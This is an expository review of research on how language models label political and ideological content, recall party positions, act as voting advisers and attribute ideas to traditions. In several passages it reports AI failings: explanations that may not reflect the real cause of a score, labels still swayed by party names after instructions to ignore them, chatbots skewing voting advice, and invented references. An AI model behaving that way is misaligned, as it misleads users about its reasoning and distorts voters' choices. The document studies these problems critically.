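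Two of the explanations that models gave with their scores suggest that they judged whether the stated author would hold the view instead of whether the view was right. DeepSeek gave a text supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 lowered its score for a text favouring universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the proposal didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale chose these extreme cases as illustrations, and a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its score.

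They also get the value of testimony backwards. By Loi's argument about the conservative institute and the carbon tax, a claim is stronger evidence when it comes from an unexpected speaker, but here an unexpected speaker left the claim with no support.

### Judging an outlet by its name

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 news sources and asked it to place each one on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. They compared its ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers rate outlets by reading their coverage. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.89. On average, GPT-4 placed outlets 0.08 of a step further left than the reviewers did.

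That skew is tiny, but GPT-4 declined to rate about two thirds of the sources. It more often skipped obscure sites and those the reviewers considered centrist, so its ratings made the press look more polarised. For the least popular quarter of sites, the correlation fell to 0.64. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings online, so GPT-4 may have read some of them in training, in which case the high correlation would partly reflect memorisation.

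The match with human ratings is weaker for credibility. Hernandes and Corsi cite an earlier comparison of more than 7,000 sites, in which GPT's credibility ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with combined human ratings. The human rating services also disagreed among themselves, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.90. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Rotaru and colleagues in which models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. This gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the outlets may differ in accuracy.

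A swap test avoids that problem by keeping the article the same. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, found that adding an outlet's name to an unchanged article shifted the model's rating towards the outlet's known leaning.

### When a name is good evidence

Some of these label changes may not be bias, because parties do have positions. Someone who reads "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" should consider who wrote it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, who use that example, accept that names can make labels more accurate if the model's expectations are correct.

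Bayes' rule shows how much a name should count. Suppose a statement is either restrictive (*R*) or welcoming (*W*) towards immigrants, and that parties with the same stance word it in similar ways. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{text, name})}{P(W \mid \text{text, name})} = \left(\frac{P(R \mid \text{name})}{P(W \mid \text{name})}\right)^{w} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid R)}{P(\text{text} \mid W)}$$

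The first term on the right is the party's record, and the second is the evidence in the wording. With *w* = 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. Setting *w* to 0 ignores the name, and setting it above 1 gives the name too much weight.

To take invented numbers, say that 80% of a party's past statements on immigration were restrictive, so its record gives odds of 4 to 1. One new statement is so vague that its wording fits either stance equally well. Another promises to help immigrants become teachers, in words that are 12 times as likely from a welcoming author as from a restrictive one. The probability that each statement is restrictive is then:

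| Weight on the name | Vague statement | Teacher statement |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 (ignored) | 50% | 8% |
| *w* = 1 (correct) | 80% | 25% |
| *w* = 2 (too heavy) | 94% | 57% |

A reasonable reader uses the party's name to interpret the vague statement but still calls the teacher statement welcoming. Giving the name too much weight lets the party's reputation override what it wrote.

A swap test alone can't distinguish the last two rows, because the judgment changes in both. It shows only that *w* is above zero. To find out whether *w* is too large, a researcher would need statements whose real authors and stances are known, and would check whether about 80% of those the model rates "80% likely to be restrictive" are restrictive.

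The party's record can also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared how their simulated voters ranked the three leaders with the rankings in 48 monthly surveys of real Spaniards. Among right-wing respondents, the order matched in every survey up to December 2024 but in only four of the 20 since, as these voters came to like Abascal more. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, which could explain the mismatch, but the comparison can't prove it.

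When the task is to judge the text alone, using the party's name is a mistake, even if the model gives it exactly the right weight. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the party has softened its position. A model that uses the name will label every vague statement restrictive, including the one in five that isn't, so the data will understate any change.

Readers face a similar problem. Someone who already knows the party's record will count it twice if they take the model's 80% as a fact about the wording. Their odds go from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, or 94%, as in the overweighted row of the table. The arithmetic is correct, but the reader couldn't tell from the label that the 80% already reflected the party's name.

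So the reply works if the question is what the party probably means, but not if the question is what the text says. The Austrian coding instructions asked about the statement, and one version explicitly told the models to disregard the party. Under that version, the party's name should have had no effect on the labels, but it still did.

### Hiding the name

Telling a model to ignore a name doesn't work, so a more reliable method is blind labelling, in which software removes the name before the model sees the text. Yeste and colleagues replaced the three leaders, their parties, their campaign slogans and other users' handles with neutral placeholders.

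A post can reveal its author even without a name. For example, a post that speaks for the government can only be from Sánchez. Without names, Abascal's posts averaged a score of −0.35, compared with 0.47 for Sánchez's and 0.28 for Feijóo's. The simulated voters may have disliked what Abascal wrote, or the model may have recognised him as the author.

Names inside the text are harder to deal with. Yeste and colleagues kept the names of other politicians because many posts about corruption would make no sense without them, but these names can also affect the label. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) estimated how the tone of American news articles towards particular people and parties affected the ideology that readers assigned to the articles. For both human experts and models, sentiment towards Democratic figures such as Barack Obama shifted the label to the left, and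 sentiment towards Donald Trump shifted it to the right. An answer with a warm tone towards one politician may therefore get a partisan label regardless of the policy it supports.

Blinding also removes useful information. In the example above, it leaves the vague statement at 50%, when a reader who knew the party could have said 80%. The loss can be large for news, where bias is often subtle. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that models struggled to infer an article's political leaning from its text but recognised it almost perfectly from the outlet's name.

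The best compromise is to label the text twice, first without the name and then with it, and to show both results when they differ. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study on idw, a German science news service, recommends a similar check for anyone who uses a model to evaluate texts. For the vague statement, the disclosure might read, "The wording is unclear, but this party usually favours restrictions." A reader can then see which part comes from the text and which from the party's reputation, although the second part is only as reliable as the model's knowledge of the party.

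## Can models say from memory where a party stands?

Researchers test how much a model knows about a party by naming the party and an issue without providing any text. The model has to answer from its parametric knowledge. Chatbots rely on the same knowledge when they call a position "the Green view" without looking anything up.

### What counts as the right answer

Scoring such answers requires a record of where each party stands. Many studies use expert surveys such as Chapel Hill's. Experts can consider speeches, votes and manifestos together, but *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* (2023) notes that they generally get no instructions for turning a party's positions into a point on the scale. That makes their ratings harder to compare, and experts can also be biased or mistaken.

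Manifesto coding relies on documents rather than memory. In the Manifesto Project, which covers 67 countries, trained coders split each manifesto into short statements and assign each statement to one category, such as environmental protection. The project then publishes the percentage of the manifesto in each category. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* points out that this ties the measure to what parties commit to in writing.

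The percentages measure salience, or how much attention a party gives an issue, not which side it takes. Two parties can give immigration equal attention but want opposite policies.

A third kind of record comes from the parties themselves. Before German elections, a public agency runs an online tool called Wahl-O-Mat, in which parties agree, disagree or stay neutral on about 38 statements. Voters respond to the same statements and see which parties match them best.

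### Ordering four parties, placing one

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, used manifesto coding to test seven models on the four largest parties in Japan and the four largest in South Korea. They chose ten issues and sorted each party's percentages into four levels:

| Share of the manifesto | Level of emphasis |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | Not a stated priority |
| 1% to under 5% | Minor |
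| 5% to under 10% | Moderate |
| 10% or more | Major, or a core priority |

The model answered two kinds of questions about each issue. In the placement task, it said how much one party emphasizes the issue. In the ordering task, it named which of four parties in a country emphasize the issue most and least. Each question began a new conversation, so the model couldn't copy its earlier answers.

The table compares the models with the best fixed answer, such as always naming the same party. The last column is the corrected score *g* from the first section, which is negative when a model does worse than the fixed answer.

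| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% | 0.46 |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% | 0.28 |
| Place one party at the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% | −0.25 |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% | −1.13 |

The models could often order the parties, but they placed them less accurately than a program that always printed "not a stated priority". The second row slightly overstates the models' ability, because several parties often tied for least emphasis and picking a party at random would have been right 35.3% of the time.

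These figures leave out one of the ten issues, "Economic Goals", because its name is misleading. Coders use that category only for general economic statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. The models confidently called it a core priority for such parties.

The models were best at ordering the parties by emphasis when the parties differed. On the six issues with a clear spread, the models correctly named the party with the most emphasis 69.6% of the time. On three issues that all four parties emphasized equally, the figure was 34.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 25% expected by chance.

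### How the order can survive when every level is wrong

An invented example shows how a model can pass one test and fail the other:

| Party | Share of manifesto | Correct level | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | Moderate | Major |
| B | 3% | Minor | Moderate |
| C | 2% | Minor | Moderate |
| D | 0.4% | Not a priority | Minor |

All four placements are wrong, but the model still ranks A highest and D lowest. The real errors were also overestimates. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, when the true figure was 33.7%.

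Attia and Chudziak then ranked the parties by the levels each model had given them. When a single party ranked highest or lowest, it was the right one 52.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the models compared the parties directly, a difference well within chance. Yet only 24.3% of the levels used in those rankings were correct.

Their explanation is that people write about parties by comparing them. A newspaper might report that one party cares more about welfare than its rivals, but hardly anyone writes that welfare takes up 12% of its manifesto. A model trained on such text could learn how parties rank on welfare without learning what share of each manifesto it takes up.

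Attia and Chudziak repeated the questions with the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt, to check that the models could use the scale. Placement accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%, so the models could understand the labels and the scoring method worked for correct answers. But because the prompt contained the answers, the result doesn't prove that missing knowledge caused the earlier failure. The models may have had a rough idea of each party's emphasis but been unable to translate it into four levels.

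Some of the upward shift may reflect a disagreement about what "priority" means. The paper describes a question that offered labels such as "a core priority" without the percentages behind them, and in ordinary speech a party can treat defence as a priority while spending 3% of its manifesto on it. A finer scale could help settle this, but no one has yet run the test with one.

The sample is also small, with eight parties and 20 ordering questions per model, all in English. It includes only the best-known parties, because a pilot had shown that models know little about minor ones. Several of the models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier.

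### Declining to answer

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered "unknown" to 54.2% of the placement questions, Mistral Large to 1.4%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to none. All the models had that option and the same instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. The difference must therefore come from how readily each model answers "unknown", but the study can't show what in their training produced it.

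Claude Sonnet attempted only about 33 questions and got about 45% of them right. Counting every question, it was correct on 20.8%, compared with 25.5% for Gemini, but it was two or more levels off on only 2.8%, compared with 43.7% for Gemini. The questions it attempted may have been easier. Even so, a reader would be better off with Claude Sonnet's answers, because a missing label does less harm than a wrong one given confidently.

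### Left and right from a name alone

Salience, or how much a party emphasizes an issue, may be especially hard for models to recall. Attia and Chudziak cite a 2026 study by Benoit and Laver in which models recovered a party's emphasis on an issue less well than its position. Attia and Chudziak's own results could therefore understate how well models recall which side a party takes.

Denney and DiGiuseppe describe a 2025 study in which Di Leo and colleagues gave a model only the names of two European parties at a time and asked it to choose the more right-wing one. The researchers collected 347,801 such comparisons, covering European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a left-right scale. The resulting positions closely matched those from expert surveys and agreed least with those from manifesto coding.

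That pattern makes sense if models mostly learn a party's reputation. Experts also judge parties partly by reputation, but a party's manifesto can differ from its reputation. The published survey results may also have been in the models' training data, as may the ratings of news outlets.

Another 2025 study, by Caliskan and colleagues, found that models place extreme parties closer to the middle than human coders do. If two parties belong at 5 and 95 on a left-right scale, a model might place them at 20 and 80. The order would still be right, but both parties would seem more moderate than they are.

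### German parties, one statement at a time

Knowing a party's general direction is not enough to predict its answer to a particular question. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) collected 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten state elections and one federal election. They asked six models whether a named party had answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and counted only exact matches as correct. All six models had limited accuracy, though GPT-4o did best. They were least accurate on the two big parties of the centre, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the conservative CDU-CSU.

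One plausible reason is that a party near the edge of the spectrum usually answers as its reputation suggests. A centre party sides with the left on some statements and with the right on others, so a model has to have learned each answer separately.

A model that knows only a party's stated aims could easily get its position wrong, even if the party is at the edge of the political spectrum. In Saxony-Anhalt, the far-right AfD disagreed that Jewish institutions need permanent police guards, although it began its written explanation by saying that it wants to ensure their protection permanently.

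Batzner and colleagues ran their tests in January 2025 on models that are now old. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, ran a larger test on somewhat newer models. They asked 39 models for 4,788 public answers that 64 parties gave before the last four federal elections. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini did best, each getting 67.1% right. Random guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%, and the typical small European model got 31%.

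AI tools that look up parties' positions can still get them wrong. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) tested AI voting aids before Germany's 2025 election. According to TU Dortmund University, whose researchers ran the test, wahl.chat's answers differed from the parties' Wahl-O-Mat positions in one case in four, and wahlweise.info's in one in two. The answers also depended heavily on how the user worded the question.

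Wahl.chat draws on party manifestos, so it doesn't rely on memory alone. But Attia and Chudziak's 95.6% result came from prompts that stated the correct level. A real tool has to find the right passage and interpret it, and the manifesto may not address the statement.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

A voting adviser needs to know where the parties stand to find the one closest to the user. Some people already use chatbots as voting advisers. Before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

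Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested the matching on 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025. In a survey, these people had given their positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate from 1 to 11, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only those answers and recommended a party for each voter. Atkinson and Saproza compared its choice with the party that had the highest score on

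$$C_j = -\sum_{i} w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

where *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is party *j*'s position according to the Chapel Hill experts, and *wᵢ* is the issue's importance to the voter. A score of zero means perfect agreement.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for 68% of voters. But it recommended the AfD to 29% of all voters, compared with about 19% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. When Gemini chose a different party from the formula, it was usually one on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the formula had matched with the CDU-CSU or the economically liberal FDP, and most of the recommendations that Die Linke lost went to the SPD.

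A model can put the parties in the right order and still recommend the wrong one if it gets their exact positions wrong. For example, a voter might be at 8 on an immigration scale where higher numbers mean tighter limits, with two parties at 7 and 10. The first party is closer. A model that places the parties at 5 and 10 has the order right but would recommend the second, because 8 is three points from 5 and only two from 10.

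Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may similarly have treated the CDU-CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts did, but they couldn't confirm this. Gemini may also have favoured the AfD because so much has been written about it, or weighed the issues differently from the voters.

Still, for just over half of the voters, the party Gemini recommended was closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. The gain was larger for people with little interest in politics. These results are based on only three issues, though, and people also choose parties for other reasons, such as trust in their leaders.

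An earlier Dutch test had worse results. Before the October 2025 election, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting tools (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and each received 200 typical voter profiles for every party in parliament, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025).

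The chatbots' top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. They almost never recommended some smaller parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile exactly matched those parties' views.

The authority's announcement doesn't give the share of profiles matched to the right party, but its figures imply a minimum error rate. The authority and the news coverage name eleven parties, and every party had the same number of profiles. The two parties recommended most often were therefore the right answer for at most 2 in 11 profiles, or 18%. They received 56% of the recommendations, so at least 38% of all recommendations were wrong.

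Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner. He thought a chatbot might pick a well-known party as a safe choice, or fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. Fame can't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also surprisingly often recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage.

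Chatbots did not always favour the best-known parties in Denmark either. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Copenhagen built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire (press release, *Researchers*, 2026). The chatbots recommended the Red-Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put Venstre, a long-established liberal party, first for any of these voters.

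### Wording a label that relies on memory

When a model relies only on memory, "further left than party B" is usually a safer label than "strongly left". The comparison requires only the order of the two parties, which models recall more accurately. "Strongly left" also requires an estimate of how far left the party is, and models get such estimates wrong and tend to make extreme parties look moderate. The evidence is indirect because Attia and Chudziak tested emphasis rather than left-right position, but the European studies of party names suggest the same.

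Parties should be compared on a specific issue, since a single left-right scale leaves out a lot, and the comparison should use a rival whose position clearly differs. When parties held nearly the same position, the models ordered them little better than by guessing. Even on issues where the parties clearly differed, the models named the wrong party about three times in ten.

A comparison such as "further left than party B" also doesn't help a reader who has never heard of party B. If the party's actual position matters, the model should look it up and name the source and year, as in "experts in the 2024 Chapel Hill survey placed this party at 2 out of 10, where 0 is furthest left". If it can't find a figure, it can give the comparison and add that it couldn't find out how far left the party is.

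## Can models place an idea in its intellectual tradition?

A school of thought such as liberalism or utilitarianism has no official body to confirm what it stands for, as a political party does. A model's label for an argument, such as "libertarian", can still be true or false, but what would make it true depends on whether it refers to the argument's conclusion, its reasons or its history.

The argument "Rent control should go, because it leaves fewer flats to rent and so hurts people looking for one" has a libertarian conclusion, because libertarians also want to abolish rent control.

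The argument above weighs gains and losses to people's welfare, as a utilitarian would, rather than starting from individual rights, as the American philosopher Robert Nozick does in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A follower of Nozick would object that rent control overrides the landlord's right to agree a price, even if it caused no shortage. One way to tell the two objections apart is to suppose new evidence showed that rent control increased the number of flats. The utilitarian would then drop the objection, while the follower of Nozick would keep it.

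The economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler argued in a 1946 pamphlet, *Roofs or Ceilings?*, that rent ceilings discourage new building. A writer who got the argument from them, or from a textbook that drew on them, belongs to that tradition, but someone who worked it out alone while looking for a flat does not, even if the words are identical.

So the label "the libertarian view" fits this argument's conclusion but not its reasons, and whether it fits the argument's history is unproven. A better label would be "Libertarians agree, but the reasoning is utilitarian."

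### Doctrines that a thinker could not have held

The historian Quentin Skinner warned against careless claims about history in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969). One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished the ruler's job of carrying out laws from the people's job of making them. Later readers took this for the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of a debate about how the Roman Republic became an empire. The debate began about two centuries after Marsilius died, so he could not have meant to contribute to it.

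Skinner concluded that historians should not claim that a person meant something they could never have accepted as a description of their meaning. He also argued that matching doctrines do not prove that one writer influenced another, because the later writer may have found the idea elsewhere or reached it independently.

For a model's labels, this rules out "Marsilius believed in the separation of powers" but allows "Marsilius's distinction resembles the later separation of powers". It also allows a model to work out what a thinker's principles imply for a case the thinker never considered, as long as it doesn't present the result as the thinker's own opinion.

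Another difficulty is that people disagree about what the names of traditions mean. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie discussed words such as "democracy", "art" and "social justice", which people on all sides treat as praise. They often appeal to the same admired examples but dispute who is really following them. "Liberal" is disputed in much the same way, since supporters of free markets and supporters of the welfare state both claim to follow John Stuart Mill.

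People disagree about what counts as liberal, and no neutral answer key can settle the dispute, so it is better for a model to write "liberal in Rawls's sense" than "the liberal view". Some labels are still plainly wrong. For example, calling Nozick a Rawlsian is wrong under any definition of liberalism, because he did not accept Rawls's theory of justice.

### Rawls and Nozick among the triangles

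*Triangles, Justice, and AI* (Asghari and Biały, 2025) tests whether models can apply the theories of John Rawls and Robert Nozick to a case that neither wrote about. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities only if these brought the greatest benefit to the worst off (the "difference principle"). Nozick held that a distribution is just, however unequal, if people acquired their holdings fairly and transferred them voluntarily, and if past injustices have been corrected.

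The prompt described a world of sentient triangles, squares, pentagons and other flat shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its number of angles. Each model had to explain what would make this world just according to Rawls, and then according to Nozick. Asghari and Biały found nothing similar on Google, so the models probably had no ready-made answer to copy.

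They first checked whether the models had met the two philosophers' writing, using a measure called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = P(w_1, \dots, w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to a passage of *N* words. A perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty about each word was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. In the four models that allowed this check, a famous passage by Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0 and one by Nozick between 3.2 and 13.9. A colleague's unpublished remark scored 140 or more. The models had therefore almost certainly been trained on both philosophers' best-known lines, and most of them predicted Rawls's better.

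Asghari and Biały then graded the answers as they would grade students' essays. Recall meant stating the theory's main ideas, application meant using them on the shapes, and reflection meant questioning and justifying the answer. The table shows how many of the seven models succeeded.

| Level | Rawls | Nozick |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 7 | 4, and 1 partly |
| Application | 5, and 1 partly | 4 |
| Reflection | 1 | 1 |

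Only QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, managed all three. It compared a shape's angles to the talents people are born with, and first proposed compensating the shapes that have more of them. It then pointed out that the difference principle permits some inequality, so a council of triangles could be just if its policies improved the lives of hexagons. On Nozick, it first raised equal opportunities for all shapes, but noted that this was closer to Rawls's concerns and settled on a test of fair acquisition, voluntary transfer and respect for rights.

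The weakest models mixed up the two theories. Qwen2.5-7B called Nozick's theory "justice as fairness", which is Rawls's name for his own, and credited Nozick with the difference principle. Llama-3.1-8B made a similar mistake. Both also misread the scenario and tried to help the shapes with fewer angles, which were already ahead.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 made an error that readers would be less likely to notice. It recalled Rawls correctly, but then proposed broadly egalitarian measures that Rawls did not specifically endorse.

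Asghari and Biały tested only one scenario on models from 2024, and their answer key was their own reading of the two philosophers. They also acknowledge that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points, which may have helped QwQ-32B. The prompt named the philosopher, whereas a model that labels an argument has to infer the tradition from the reasons. A model that explains Nozick well could still call every argument against rent control libertarian.

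### Reasoning under a named ethical theory

*MoReBench* (2025) includes a larger test of the same kind. Its theory subset has 150 moral dilemmas, 30 for each of five Western theories. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote criteria for what good reasoning under the theory should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 to +3. Another model then checked each tested model's reasoning against the criteria. A score of 100 means that the reasoning met every positive criterion and no negative one.

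| Theory | Its central question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on this principle? | 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Which act produces the most pleasure and least pain? | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | What would a person of good character do? | 58.0 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | What would self-interested people agree to? | 56.7 |

The fifth theory, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, bases morality on principles no one could reasonably reject. Scores on it ranged from 41.3 to 72. Contractualism and contractarianism have similar names and both belong to the social contract tradition, but they can lead to different answers, so the label "social contract" alone doesn't distinguish them. For example, the self-interested bargainers in contractarianism have little reason to include someone who has nothing to offer them, but under contractualism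 that person could reasonably reject being left out.

The researchers suggest that models may do better on Kant and Bentham because academic writing covers them more. The gaps between models were larger than the gaps between theories. On virtue ethics, for example, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. But the main analysis graded the reasoning that models produced before their final answer, and the makers of closed models usually release only a summary of that reasoning, so Gemini may have lost marks for steps the summary left out.

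These tests specify which theory a model should use. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons models give when no theory is specified. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. A second model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, based on results such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological, based on duties or rules such as treating everyone equally.

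In half of the comparison, the models reasoned first and then decided. In the other half, they decided first and then explained. The measure of their leaning was

$$\text{CDGap} = p_{\text{consequentialist}} - p_{\text{deontological}}$$

where each *p* is a share of the reasons given. Since every reason counts as one or the other, a gap of 0.230 means that 61.5% were consequentialist.

| Average across models | Reasons first | Decision first |
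|---|---|---|
| CDGap | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Consequentialist share of reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Score for saving more people (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract describes a move from deontological reasoning to consequentialist explanation. But on these averages, both the reasoning and the later explanation lean consequentialist, and the explanation does so more strongly.

The last row shows that the order of reasoning and deciding also changed the decisions, so the two sets of reasons often belong to different choices. The difference between them therefore doesn't establish that models decide for one reason and report another. Models that decided first saved fewer people, even though they appealed more to results. Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given beforehand matched the models' choices more closely than explanations given afterwards, though they can't show that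 those reasons caused the choices.

The classification itself is debatable. Samway and colleagues count "save the vulnerable" as deontological, but a consequentialist might also save a child first because the child has longer to live. The same models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when the groups were the same size. A statement such as "this model reasons like a utilitarian" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the question the model was answering.

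### Traditions outside Western philosophy

Few of the tests on Western philosophy have an answer key that specialists generally agree on. Islamic law is easier to test because its schools have recognised books and recorded rulings. The four main Sunni schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, accept one another as valid but often rule differently. For example, the Shafi'i school holds that the community as a whole must ensure that the five daily prayers take place in congregation. The Hanbali school makes attendance each individual's duty, and the Maliki school only recommends it. A model that answered that Islam requires attendance would misreport at least one school's position.

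*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,200 multiple-choice questions on Islamic law, built from an encyclopedia of the four schools. Of these, 820 ask for a named school's ruling. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked a sample of the wider question set and approved 207 of 213 questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.1% of the 3,200 law questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. One recurring error among the models was giving another school's ruling.

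Abdelaal and colleagues asked another 800 questions that named no school and offered four answers, each correct for a different school. A model with no preference should choose each school about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, yet the paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5's leaning remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 models. These results are inconsistent, because a share of 35.6% over 800 questions would easily remain significant after that correction. It is therefore unclear how strongly models favour one school by default. Even a small leaning matters, because a Maliki may get a Hanbali ruling without being told which school it comes from.

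Models do worse when they have to write the answer themselves. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts from seven schools of Islamic law, the four Sunni schools and three others. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.65%. The questions were also more specialised, so the format alone may not explain the drop. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified which school a book belongs to about 90% of the time. Only five questions asked models to compare the positions of jurists or schools, too few to rank the models on that skill.

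Some of the questions contained a false premise, such as one that called a famous Hanafi work a "major Maliki work" and asked what it revealed about Maliki methods. Six of the nine models accepted false premises more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. A user who names the wrong tradition may therefore get a detailed answer that supports the mistake.

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) scores answers about Christianity by the standards of the tradition named in the question. A model loses marks if it presents defined Catholic dogma, such as the authority that bishops inherit from the apostles, as private opinion. This is a sensible way to handle contested concepts because it tests whether a model accurately describes what Catholics teach, without judging who the true Christians are. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites a Catholic case study in which models blended distinct theological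 claims into general perspectives, an error that this scoring rule should catch.

Models can also leave a tradition out. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes a study in which 27 models answered 150 everyday ethical questions, on subjects such as grief and honesty, and mentioned religion less often than the people surveyed had expected.

*HistoLens* (2024) used language models to analyse a Chinese debate from the first century BC about state monopolies on salt and iron. It labelled passages as Confucian or Legalist, the school that favoured strict laws and a strong state. One passage names Shang Yang, a leading Legalist, but is labelled Confucian because the speaker is attacking his harsh laws, so a model that relied on names would get it wrong. *Fùxì* (2025) tests whether models can trace famous quotations and idioms to ancient Chinese texts. Comparable tests on Indian, African or Indigenous philosophy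 are hard to find, so good results on Kant or the Sunni schools don't show that a model can place an idea in those traditions.

### Who said it?

A quotation should be the easiest link to check, because it has an author and usually a page. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models who wrote thousands of quotations, split into two sets. In each set, authors from different demographic groups were about equally famous. Leading models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for about 25% to 27% of the quotations in one set and 21% to 23% in the other. At least six of the models scored below 10% on both.

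The models had no web search and little or no step-by-step reasoning, and the balancing removed many very famous names. The models would probably do better on Kant and Marx. The authors were also not mainly philosophers, so the results are only indirect evidence about intellectual traditions.

A model can score low by naming the wrong person or by naming no one. A second prompt, which asked only for the context of the quotation, makes it possible to tell these cases apart. The results for the first set are roughly as follows.

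| Model | Right author | No author | Wrong author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16% | 34% | 49% |

Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, named the right author slightly more often than GPT-5.1, but it named a wrong one for almost half of the quotations. The software counted any name that looked like an author's, so some of the wrong names may be people mentioned for another reason. Even so, when either model gave a name unprompted, it was usually wrong.

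GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also about 10 percentage points more accurate on white male authors than on any other group in the first set, although the groups were equally famous as measured by the number of Google results for each name. A model that credits ideas from memory may therefore make a tradition look whiter and more male than it is.

Popular attributions are sometimes wrong. People often credit "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato, but the philosopher George Santayana wrote it in 1922. In an example from *REAL* (2025), a small Qwen model was asked about this line but discussed two other sayings and credited one to Nietzsche. The best available correction in that example was that people often attribute the line to Plato without definite evidence.

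Models also invent works. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models made up between 11.4% and 56.8% of their academic references, though that range covers all references, not just books credited to famous thinkers. Real books can also be credited to the wrong author. One of Elmahjub and colleagues' false-premise questions attributes *Al-Kafi*, a collection by the Shi'i scholar al-Kulayni, to a jurist who lived about three centuries later.

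Naming an author falls far short of tracing an idea's history. There seems to be no benchmark that tests whether a model can show how an argument passed from one writer to the next, which is the kind of claim Skinner thought needed the most evidence.

### Imitations that flatten and exaggerate

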